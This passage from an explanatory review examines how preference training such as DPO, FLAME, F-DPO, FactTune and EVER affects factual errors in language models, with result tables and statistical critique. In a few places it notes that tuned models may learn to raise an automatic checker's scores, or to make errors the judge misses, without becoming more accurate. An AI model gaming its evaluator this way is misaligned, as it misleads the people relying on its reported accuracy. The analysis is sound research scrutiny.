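The sample is small for comparing two models. If 60% of one model's answers and 50% of the other's contain an error, the standard error of that ten-point difference is about five points, assuming the two sets are independent. A smaller gain could easily be due to chance, and the counts for a single error type would be even smaller. New annotators may also be stricter or more lenient than the students who labelled answers in the original study, so they have to label the starting model's answers again alongside the tuned model's. FavaBench's prompts cover topics such as an Italian football club, styles of cheesecake and the height of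 the Burj Khalifa, so a model that makes fewer errors on them may still make as many as before on a question about drug interactions.

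## Why ordinary preference data can increase false claims

An ordinary preference pair records which of two answers a person or a judging model preferred, and they may have preferred it for reasons other than accuracy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, by Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, illustrates this with a question about the capital of Australia. One answer is "Canberra", and the other is a fuller, confident sentence naming Sydney, which an annotator can mark as chosen even though it is false. The DPO loss does not depend on whether the chosen answer is correct, so training then makes the Sydney answer more probable relative to the correct one.

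False claims can also increase even when no annotator picks a false answer over a true one. If annotators usually prefer the longer answer, the model learns to write more. On subjects it has learned little about, much of the extra text will be wrong.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which standard rewards favoured longer and more detailed answers, and other work suggesting that a single preference score under-represents factuality. The rubric given to its judging model, taken from a study of self-rewarding models, shows how this could happen. It awards up to five points in total, for relevance, covering the question, usefulness, a well-organised reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and expert and engaging quality, and none of these points explicitly depends on the answer being true.

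### FLAME and the two stages of training

Lin and colleagues investigated where in the usual sequence of SFT and preference training a model becomes less accurate. They first studied only biographies. Llama 2 7B wrote training biographies of about 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The team then used these to train copies of the model in different ways, and scored the biographies these copies wrote of the 183 people in the FActScore test set.

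| Llama 2 7B | Claims supported | Correct / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory, more accurate one chosen | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval answer chosen, memory answer rejected | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

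In the last row, the chosen answers came from a much more accurate source than the rejected ones, yet training on them produced by far the least accurate model. Lin and colleagues think the retrieved passages supplied facts the model had never learned, which would match what Gekhman and colleagues found for SFT. That may not be the whole explanation. The biographies written with retrieval contained about 34 claims each, slightly fewer than those written from memory, but the model trained to prefer the retrieval-based ones wrote about 48 per biography, so it can't have picked up that length by copying the chosen answers.

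The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and instructions of every kind. For the ordinary method, the team fine-tuned the model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from the Open Assistant collection. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and scored them with the five-point rubric. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction formed a preference pair.

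FLAME changes both SFT and DPO, but only for instructions that call for facts. The model itself classifies the instructions, labelling a request for a brief history of coffee as factual, but not a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For SFT, FLAME replaces the human answers to the 1,013 factual instructions with answers sampled from the pretrained model. For DPO, it adds 4,211 pairs in which the chosen answer has the larger share of claims that a fact-checking model could verify against Wikipedia. It discards any such pair whose two answers differ by more than half a point in rubric score, which keeps the factuality pairs from working against helpfulness.

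The next table shows the share of claims that are supported, with the number of false claims per answer in brackets. "Alpaca Fact" consists of the 241 factual instructions in AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for comparing models' helpfulness.

| Llama 2 70B | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | 141 FavaBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 44.7% (26.8) | 38.6% (29.0) | 54.4% (25.8) |
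| The same, then ordinary DPO | 42.3% (35.0) | 41.6% (34.6) | 52.9% (26.8) |
| The same, then DPO with factuality pairs added | 44.9% (30.3) | 45.0% (28.7) | 56.4% (23.3) |
| FLAME, with both stages changed | 47.9% (28.5) | 48.7% (25.5) | 58.9% (22.2) |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own version | 33.2% (43.6) | 39.3% (36.4) | 47.5% (31.3) |

Ordinary DPO increased the number of false claims per answer on all three sets, by 31% on the biographies. But the number of correct claims also rose, and on Alpaca Fact it rose faster, so factual precision there improved by three points. Answers were 22% longer on the biographies and over 60% longer on the other two sets. For this model, ordinary preference training mainly made its answers longer, and the effect on the share of false claims was small and inconsistent.

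SFT seems to have reduced accuracy more than DPO did. When the pretrained model was prompted with a few example biographies, 53.1% of its claims were supported. SFT on human answers lowered that by 8.4 points, and ordinary DPO lowered it by another 2.4. FLAME recovered about half of the total loss, so the model was still less accurate on biographies than before any fine-tuning, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

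FLAME improved accuracy without making answers less helpful. A GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary recipe 51.2% of the time. Starting from the ordinary SFT model, DPO on factuality pairs alone reached 47.1% on biographies, but its answers won only 40.8% of comparisons. The fact-checker behind these gains was rather poor. When the team ranked FavaBench's human-annotated answers by the number of errors it found, the correlation with the human ranking was only 0.34 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement).

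In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary DPO model answered a question about Marianne McAndrew, an obscure subject, with a detailed biography containing many wrong facts, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter biography. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung. This fits the hypothesis that preference training changes how readily a model makes claims more than the information it has stored.

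### Differences between fields

Most of this evidence comes from biographies and general questions. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured hallucination separately in several fields with HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions, 1,535 of them on biomedicine. GPT-4 extracts the factual statements from each answer and judges them true, false or unknown without consulting any documents. Only statements it judges false count as hallucinations.

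Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces hallucination but that the effect depends on the field. This conflicts with any simple claim that human feedback makes models less truthful. They tested training methods on a subset of 1,000 questions, about 200 per field. With 200 answers from each of two models and error rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so moderate differences between fields could be due to chance.

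Their scores for the full set include two early OpenAI models that allow a rough comparison in biomedicine. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. The share of biomedical answers containing at least one false statement rose from 34.9% to 46.4%, while the average share of false statements within an answer fell slightly, from 15.1% to 14.3%. As with FLAME's baseline, whether the model looks better or worse depends on the measure, and longer answers would explain the pattern. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback, did much better on both measures (14.7% and 3.6%). The three models differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF, but a model trained with human feedback clearly need not have a high error rate on medical questions.

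### How F-DPO corrects the labels

If some chosen answers are less accurate than the rejected ones, an obvious remedy is to find those pairs and swap their labels. Chaduvula and colleagues published F-DPO, a method built on this idea, in July 2026.

They started from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a label $h$, with 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. To obtain more pairs with a clear difference, the team had a language model rewrite correct answers with two or three plausible errors. They then sampled from the combined data to balance the types of pair. Wherever the chosen answer had the label 1 and the rejected answer the label 0, they swapped the two, which they call label flipping. The final set had 45,000 pairs:

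- 20,000 with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one
- 15,000 with two factual answers
- 10,000 with two hallucinated answers

The loss also treats these groups differently. Write $m$ for the DPO margin and $d = h_l - h_w$ for the difference between the labels of the rejected and chosen answers. After flipping, $d$ is 1 for the 20,000 mixed pairs and 0 for the rest. The loss for one pair, and its slope with respect to the margin, are

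$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda d)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\lambda d - m)\big)$$

When $d = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. When $d = 1$, the margin must reach the penalty $\lambda$ before the loss equals its value at the start of ordinary DPO training. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$.

The following figures are values of the factor $\sigma(\beta(\lambda - m))$, which determines how strongly a mixed pair influences the model. They assume $\beta = 0.1$, as in FLAME, because the paper does not give a value.

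| Penalty $\lambda$ | Pull at margin 0 | Pull at margin 20 | Pull at margin 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

The penalty of 100 only doubles the pull of a mixed pair at the start of training and has its main effect later. In ordinary DPO, the pull weakens once the model clearly favours the chosen answer. With the penalty it hardly weakens, and at a margin of 50 it is nearly 150 times as strong as in ordinary DPO. The loss is then almost linear in $m$. To reach a margin of 100, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about $10^{43}$. In practice, when the pull ends depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so $\beta$ no longer does much to limit drift from the reference model on these pairs.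 The table also suggests why the team saw diminishing returns from very large penalties, since the pull can hardly increase once it is close to 1.

### What F-DPO changed

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored each model's answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinated. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers on prompts held out from the preference data and on AlpacaEval.

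| Model | Held-out: base | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: base | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
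| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |

Ordinary DPO raised the held-out rate in five of the seven models. The held-out rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 answers per model. With that many answers, only the rises for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B exceed two standard errors. The rate also rose in six of the seven models on AlpacaEval, so the direction is fairly consistent. But ordinary DPO's largest change in the table was an improvement, with Qwen3-8B's rate falling from 42.4% to 30.2%.

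An ablation gives better evidence that mislabelled pairs cause the damage. The team ran ordinary DPO on five of the models after flipping the labels of misordered pairs, with no penalty. Qwen2-7B's rate was 17.6%, compared with 23.8% without flipping and 18.2% before training. Llama-3-8B's rate was 26.0%, almost exactly its base rate, and the two largest models ended below their base rates. Correcting the order of the pairs removed essentially all of the harm in each of the four models that ordinary DPO had made worse. The size of the effect may not carry over to other preference data, because the team balanced the types of pair before flipping them, so the share of misordered pairs in training may differ from the share in Skywork.

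They also tried the penalty without flipping, and concluded from the improved results that the method tolerates wrong labels. But if they applied the formula as printed, this version in effect deleted the misordered pairs, which would explain the improvement more simply. For a misordered pair, $d$ is −1, so the margin inside the loss becomes $m + 100$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weight of such a pair at the start of training is about 0.00005.

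The complete F-DPO method produced lower hallucination rates than ordinary DPO on the held-out prompts for every model, and repeating the test with three random seeds on Llama-3.2-1B gave similar figures each time. It did not always improve on the untrained model, however. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. The headline result is Qwen3-8B's fall from 42.4% to 8.4%, but the starting rate is odd. It is more than twice the older Qwen2-7B's rate on the same prompts, yet the untrained Qwen3-8B's rate on AlpacaEval was only 1.7%. F-DPO raised that AlpacaEval rate to 3.0%, a difference of about ten answers in 805, which is too few to show real harm. The low starting rate left little room for improvement, but there was no sign of any for this model.

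### How much the judge can show

GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers and also scored the results. In both roles it was given only a question and an answer, with no evidence to check the answer against. The tuned models may therefore have learned to make errors that GPT-4o-mini does not detect.

The standards for the two roles also differed. The labelling prompt required an "extremely strict" judge and counted vague answers, unverifiable statements and missing facts as hallucination. Under the scoring prompt, the judge was supposed to avoid being harsh and give credit for correct answers. So a label of 1 in the training data can mean little more than that an answer was incomplete, while a score under 5 is supposed to mean noticeable factual problems.

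The scores measure more than factuality. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, framed as a role-play. The ordinary DPO model complied in grand language with hardly any checkable facts. GPT-4o-mini gave its response 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal conduct, and gave F-DPO's refusal 9. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that factual grounding and safety go together. But under this scoring a model can lower its "hallucination rate" by refusing harmful requests, and it is unclear how much of F-DPO's improvement came from such refusals.

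To check the judge, the team compared GPT-4o-mini's assessments with human annotations on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. That is good evidence that the judge ranks answers roughly as people do. But a judge that scored every answer two points too high could still correlate perfectly with people, so the correlation doesn't show that both would draw the line for hallucination in the same place. A single correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on answers from the tuned and untuned models, and the comparison between them depends on that.

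TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, does not rely on this judge. The team ran it on Qwen2.5-14B with 500 questions. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any false one. F-DPO raised it from 50.0% to 58.5%, or about 2.7 standard errors. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The team reads this as confirmation of harm, but the drop is within one standard error, and MC2, another multiple-choice score, rose slightly.

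The F-DPO table these figures come from has a problem, because its MC1 and MC3 scores are identical in all seven rows. MC3 normally measures how many of the true answers outrank every false one. Since many questions have several true answers, it should differ from MC1, as it does for every model in FLAME's results. MC2, the share of probability on true answers, is also lower than MC1 in every row of the F-DPO table, whereas it is higher in every row of FLAME's results. Someone may have copied a column by mistake, or the scoring code may not follow the usual definitions. Until someone reruns the test, the MC1 gain is at best a single result, not support from several measures.

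Results on multiple-choice questions and results on written answers do not reliably predict each other. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of fixed answers, which is close to what DPO trains. After F-DPO, the answers Qwen2.5-14B wrote to TruthfulQA questions had slightly less word overlap with the reference answers, which the team attributes to more cautious, concise answers. Lin and colleagues found no significant differences between their models on the multiple-choice questions, even though factual precision in long answers had changed by several points.

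### When both answers lose probability

Correct labels do not fully solve the problem, because training can lower the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one. This is called likelihood displacement, and Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call one form of it the squeezing effect.

At each position, the model gives every candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities $p$. An update that makes the rejected token $l$ less likely changes the scores $z$ as follows, where $\eta$ is the size of the step:

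$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

The other tokens gain in proportion to the probability they already have, so the most likely of them gains most. For example, a model asked when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine might favour 2016, which is wrong, after the words "The vaccine was approved in". The rejected answer continues with 2014. The chosen answer correctly gives 2019 but opens with different words, so training pushes 2019 up after those words and not after "The vaccine was approved in". The table shows the effect of one large step ($\eta = 2$), treating each year as one token. The last column shows what the same step would do if the chosen answer had used the same opening words as the rejected one.

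| Year | Before | Chosen answer opens differently | Chosen answer opens the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (wrong, in neither answer) | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 2019 (correct) | 25% | 16% | 72% |
| 2017 (wrong, in neither answer) | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 2014 (rejected) | 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

In the middle column, training has nearly eliminated 2014, consistent with the label, but it has also made the correct year less likely and a wrong year that was never part of the comparison more likely. When the two answers share their opening words, the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one act at the same position. Their effects on the other years cancel out, and the correct year becomes more likely.

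This calculation lets every score move independently. In a real network, the same weights produce the chosen and the rejected answer, so an update that lowers the score of one can lower the other as well. When the wording is matched, the two answers may continue after the year with the same words in almost the same context, and lowering the probability of those words in the rejected answer tends to lower it in the chosen one. Razin and colleagues link likelihood displacement to pairs that the model represents in similar ways.

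Displacement might help explain the worst result in FLAME's first experiment. The rejected answers were the model's own biographies, and after training the model wrote biographies with far more claims than either the chosen or the rejected ones. It had stopped writing as it did before, but it had not learned to write like the chosen answers. Lin and colleagues did not report the probabilities needed to test this, so their explanation, based on unfamiliar facts, remains at least as likely.

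F-DPO's penalty could make displacement worse, because it keeps widening the reward margin on mixed pairs long after ordinary DPO would have slowed down. Chaduvula and colleagues report that the margin grows as the penalty increases, but it can grow even while the chosen answer's log-probability falls. Tracking that log-probability separately would show whether it falls during training. Researchers would still have to sample new answers and check them to learn which answers had gained the lost probability and whether they were true.

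## Where the chosen and rejected answers come from

F-DPO repairs existing preference pairs. Most research on factuality builds new pairs, which requires deciding which of two answers contains fewer false claims. There are four main ways to do this.

| Source of the signal | What goes in | How the pair forms | Main cost | Errors it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checker | Several answers sampled from the model, plus a reference text | The answer with the larger share of supported claims wins | Checking every claim in every answer | The checker's mistakes and gaps in the reference text |
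| The model's own confidence | Several sampled answers, with no reference text | The answer whose claims the model seems surest of wins | Extra samples or judgements for each claim | Falsehoods that the model holds confidently |
| Correction | One answer from the model, usually with retrieved evidence | The corrected version beats the original | Verifying and rewriting each answer | Wrong corrections, and facts the model never learned |
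| Corruption | A true answer from a dataset or an expert | The true answer beats a version with planted errors | Little more than a call to a language model | Errors the trained model wouldn't make, and traces of how they were planted |

The first two methods normally produce on-policy pairs, in which the model being trained wrote both answers. The other two produce pairs in which at least one answer is text the model would probably not have written on its own.

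### FactTune

The founding experiment is FactTune, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues presented in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They wanted to reduce false claims in long answers without human labels. Most of the figures below come from the paper's final conference version (2024), which has larger test sets.

The team chose 463 well-known people and 295 common medical conditions, all with Wikipedia pages. They wrote one prompt for each person, asking for a short biography, and six for each condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" They trained on 288 of the people and 150 of the conditions, and tested on another 125 people and 100 conditions, with one question per condition.

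Llama 1 7B generated ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question. A FActScore claim checker, with a small fine-tuned Llama model as judge, scored each answer against the Wikipedia article. Every two answers to the same prompt formed a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one, unless their scores tied. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 288 people yield at most 12,960 pairs, and the 900 medical training questions yield at most 13,500. Before DPO, the models went through SFT on all the sampled answers, including the low-scoring ones.

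A second way of ranking the same answers needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times. The team grouped matching answers and calculated each group's share $p_i$ of the 20. They tried two scores:

$$\text{max confidence} = \max_i p_i, \qquad \text{expected confidence} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the model answers 1955 in 70% of samples and 1953 in 30%, the first score is 0.7 and the second is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Both scores depend on how the question is worded. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" leaves room for "basketball", so the scores could be low even if the model has learned that he plays the cello.

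Neither formula includes the year the biography gave, so a biography that says 1955 and one that says 1953 get the same credit for that claim, although at most one is right. The confidence ranking therefore mainly rewards a biography for addressing questions to which the model has a settled answer, and does little to favour the right answer over a wrong one to the same question.

Either ranking takes a lot of computation. The biographies contained about 20 claims each, so the 2,880 used for training needed nearly 58,000 checks against Wikipedia, or more than a million short sampled answers for the confidence score. Both methods still cost far less than paying people about $4 per biography.

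The table gives the average number of correct and false facts per answer and the average share of facts that were correct. In medical answers, a fact counts as correct only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant to the question.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct / false | Share correct | Medical: correct / false | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 69.6% | 10.0 / 6.9 | 60.0% |
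| Llama 1, claim checker | 14.5 / 3.7 | 81.2% | 12.6 / 4.2 | 74.6% |
| Llama 1, max confidence | 9.7 / 2.4 | 81.9% | 11.5 / 5.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama 2, SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama 2, claim checker | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Llama 2, max confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |

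With the claim checker, Llama 2's false facts fell by more than half on both sets while its correct facts increased, so the gain did not come from saying less. With the confidence ranking, biographies lost correct facts as well as false ones, and Llama 1's lost 28% of their correct facts. A score that rewards safe subject matter would have this effect, but correct facts increased in the medical answers under the same ranking, so that can't be the whole explanation.

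According to the abstract, the error rate was 53% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. The medical figure matches the table, but on biographies the error rate fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The 53% appears to be the proportion of the original error rate that remained.

### Does FactTune carry over from biographies to medicine?

The good medical results came from training on medical questions. Tian and colleagues trained on each set separately. They also ran one cross-test, training Llama 2 Chat on one set and testing it on the other.

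| Llama 2 Chat | Biographies: correct / false | Share correct | Medical: correct / false | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 21.41 / 6.30 | 77.4% | 9.61 / 6.69 | 61.9% |
| Trained on the same set | 20.02 / 4.38 | 82.1% | 11.94 / 6.21 | 66.7% |
| Trained on the other set | 21.06 / 5.45 | 79.6% | 11.56 / 6.66 | 63.5% |

They conclude that factuality training generalises across datasets. The evidence is decent for biographies, where training on medical questions removed about 0.85 false facts per answer. It is weak for medicine, where training on biographies left the number of false facts per answer almost unchanged (6.69 before, 6.66 after). The share of correct medical facts rose by 1.6 points, but only because answers included more correct, relevant facts. The test had only 100 medical questions, so that rise could easily be chance.

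Even training on medical questions reduced the chat model's false medical facts by only 7%, compared with 52% for the Llama 2 model that had gone through SFT. According to the paper's description of the data, Llama 1 wrote the answers. If the chat model trained on those, it learned from pairs in another model's style, which might explain part of the difference.

The same kind of checker ranked the training answers and scored the test answers, so the models could have learned to raise its scores without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues hired people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, to count the facts and errors in Llama 1's answers using a specified Wikipedia article. They report this check in the first version of the paper.

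| Share of facts judged correct | SFT only | After claim-checker training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies, checker | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical, people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical, checker | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The improvement is real by this measure, but the checker overstated the medical gain by more than half. The people also checked answers against Wikipedia, so they would have missed errors in the articles and harmful omissions from the answers.

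The style of the answers changed too. The paper's first version describes plainer sentences and less storytelling, with some biographies giving accurate facts out of chronological order. In the final version, GPT-4 rated the checker-trained model more fluent than the SFT model in only 33 of 100 comparisons, but it rated the max-confidence model more fluent than the SFT model in 75.

Training corrected a factual error in one sample biography, but another still contained one. The SFT model gave the businessman Mukesh Ambani's birthplace as Mumbai. Both tuned models correctly gave Aden, so Llama 1 had the fact available but did not always produce it. The checker-trained model's biography of Greta Gerwig included a false Oscar nomination for best actress for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not act in.

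### Asking the model to judge its own claims

Another method is to show the model a claim and ask whether it is true, rather than count repeated answers. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 split each sampled biography into claims and wrote a question for each. The Llama model then saw the question, with the claim as a proposed answer, and chose between "A. True" and "B. False". A biography's score was the average probability of "True" over its claims. Unlike FactTune's confidence scores, this score depends on the answers given in the biography, so a biography with the right year can score higher than one with the wrong year.

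The models were overconfident when judging answers, so the researchers first trained them to judge better. The team sampled answers to questions with known solutions, used a separate model to check each answer against the solution, and trained the judging model to prefer "True" for matches and "False" for the rest. The training used more than 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks. The paper describes the method as needing no external knowledge. This is true of ranking the biographies, but training the models to judge relied on known solutions.

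| Llama 2 7B, biographies | Correct / false facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.84 / 12.65 | 40.5% |
| FactTune with max confidence | 12.64 / 16.16 | 42.7% |
| Self-judging, untrained judge | 8.46 / 11.17 | 42.7% |
| Self-judging, trained judge | 12.12 / 14.44 | 46.5% |

Training the judge clearly helped. But the tuned Llama 2 made more false claims per biography than before (14.44 against 12.65), and its factual precision improved only because its correct claims increased by a larger proportion. For Llama 1, false claims fell from 16.92 to 13.49. FactTune did much worse in this rerun than in its original paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they used far fewer training prompts.

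Self-judgement was weak on medical questions. The team measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. The trained judge reached 84.7% on commonsense questions but only 60.4% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, up from 52.8% before the judge's training. Of the five question sets, it scored lower only on TruthfulQA, at 59.0%.

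For a preference pair with one correct and one wrong answer, AUROC is the probability that the judge ranks the correct answer higher. A judge with an AUROC of 60.4% would rank about 40 of every 100 such pairs backwards. Averaging over the many claims in a long answer should reduce this error rate somewhat, but not if the model's mistakes about a disease are all in the same direction.

### Requiring two weak metrics to agree

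Another way to handle unreliable judges is to use more than one and discard the pairs on which they disagree. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) applies this to the faithfulness of models' one-sentence summaries of news articles (the XSUM dataset) and Reddit posts (TL;DR).

Each model wrote both summaries in a pair. One was the best result of beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. The other was either the second-best result of the same search or the output of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The team compared each summary with its source using two lightweight metrics. SBERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and SummaC estimates whether the source implies the summary. The team kept a pair only if both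 metrics scored the same summary higher, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. They then ran DPO and scored the new summaries with AlignScore, a stronger metric that they had not used for labelling.

AlignScore rose for all four models on both datasets. BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, gained the most, rising from 61.9 to 86.6 on XSUM. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model from 82.5 to 83.2. RLHF on general human preferences lowered AlignScore by 1 to 12 points in the three models where the comparison was possible, which supports the view that training on ordinary preference data can make models less faithful.

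Training on a single metric sometimes made the newer models worse. With SummaC alone, one DeepSeek run's score on TL;DR fell from 89.1 to 85.6. Combining the metrics prevented this. Discarding cases where the metrics disagreed improved results further in 11 of 16 comparisons and slightly hurt them in the other five, so most of the protection may come from using two metrics.

The study also shows how the similarity of the two summaries interacts with the accuracy of the labels. An earlier method always treated the beam-search summary as the more faithful one. The table compares the two labelling methods for BART on XSUM, where BART scored 61.9 before DPO.

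| The two summaries | Similarity | Beam search always chosen | Two metrics agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best from beam search | 94.0% | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Beam search and greedy decoding | 82.6% | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and random sampling | 34.9% | 66.4 | 72.0 |

When the two summaries in a pair are nearly identical, they often differ only in the factual error, so the model learns a lot from accurate labels. Inaccurate labels on these pairs teach it nothing or seriously harm it. Bad labels do less harm on dissimilar pairs, because random sampling produces much less faithful summaries, but the model also learns less from them.

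These results depend heavily on automatic metrics. AlignScore and SummaC both test whether the source implies the summary, so they may misjudge the same summaries. GPT-4o-mini judged the SFT model's summaries better overall than the DPO model's in seven of the eight settings. Its explanations suggest that the DPO summaries left out details, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their models became more abstract to lower the risk of inconsistency.

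### Corrected answers

A checker can only pick the better of the answers it receives. If both contain the same error, training on the pair cannot teach the model to avoid it. Correction avoids this problem by producing a better answer. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) has the model write one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the model lists the details that could be wrong, such as dates and occupations, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It answers "true", "false" or "not enough information", either from memory or from web search results. It revises contradicted details, rewrites the sentence if it lacks support, and checks the result again before writing the next sentence, which stops an early mistake from leading to others.

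Each corrected biography was the chosen answer in 20 training pairs, with ordinary biographies of the same person as the rejected answers, for 10,000 pairs in total. The next table shows FActScore results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 36.8% without any of these methods. The middle column gives the model's score when it uses the method as it writes, and the last column gives its score when it writes unaided after DPO on biographies made with that method.

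| Method behind the chosen biographies | Used while writing | After DPO, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Correction from memory | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieved text in the prompt, no correction | 79.4% | 50.2% |
| Correction against retrieved evidence | 76.9% | 52.8% |
| Retrieved text and correction | 86.4% | 53.9% |

FactTune with a claim checker reached 45.4% in the same comparison. Every kind of correction did better, and retrieval gave the best results.

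The two columns also give evidence on whether preference training teaches new facts. Training preserved the whole gain from corrections that came from the model's own memory, but only a third to two-fifths of the gain from corrections that came from retrieved evidence. This fits the hypothesis that DPO mostly changes which of a model's possible answers it gives.

But Lin and colleagues found the opposite for retrieval. In their pilot study, choosing retrieval-based biographies over the model's own lowered factual precision to 23.5%, while Kang and colleagues report a rise of 13 points from what looks like the same kind of pair. The two studies used different retrieved evidence and different starting models. Kang and colleagues started with a chat model, and Lin and colleagues with a pretrained model that had gone through SFT on retrieval-based biographies. Kang and colleagues also report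 only the share of supported claims for their tuned models, not the number of claims or refusals, so those models may have become more accurate partly by claiming less. Nobody has compared the two set-ups directly, so we can't yet say when preferring retrieval-based answers does harm.

Correction is slow, and EVER took 115 to 196 seconds per biography with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also passes on mistakes from its verification step. People examined 300 details that it had marked "not enough information" and found that the evidence settled 11% of them, and that another 9% were matters of opinion. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method only requires a reference to support a statement, and that the reference may be wrong.

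### Corrupted answers and a circular test

Corruption starts from a true answer and uses a language model to write a false counterpart, as ChatGPT did for most of HaluEval and another model did for part of F-DPO's training data. Labelling the answers takes almost no work because the researcher knows which one is supposed to be false.

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small chat model, on 21,000 HaluEval pairs. Each pair used the dataset's reference answer as the chosen answer and a false answer from ChatGPT as the rejected one. Their detector classified 85.5% of the model's answers to 4,500 held-out prompts as hallucinated before DPO, and 37.7% after one pass of DPO.

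The authors had trained that detector on HaluEval too. It had learned to tell the dataset's true answers from its false ones, and DPO then taught the generator to write more like the true answers and less like the false ones. Any feature that separates the two groups helps with both tasks, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. The authors acknowledge this limit, calling the result a "co-evaluation" and saying that the detector is not a gold standard.

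One of their tests suggests that such features exist. They removed the source text from the detector's input, leaving only the question and the answer.

| HaluEval task | Detector F1 with source text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
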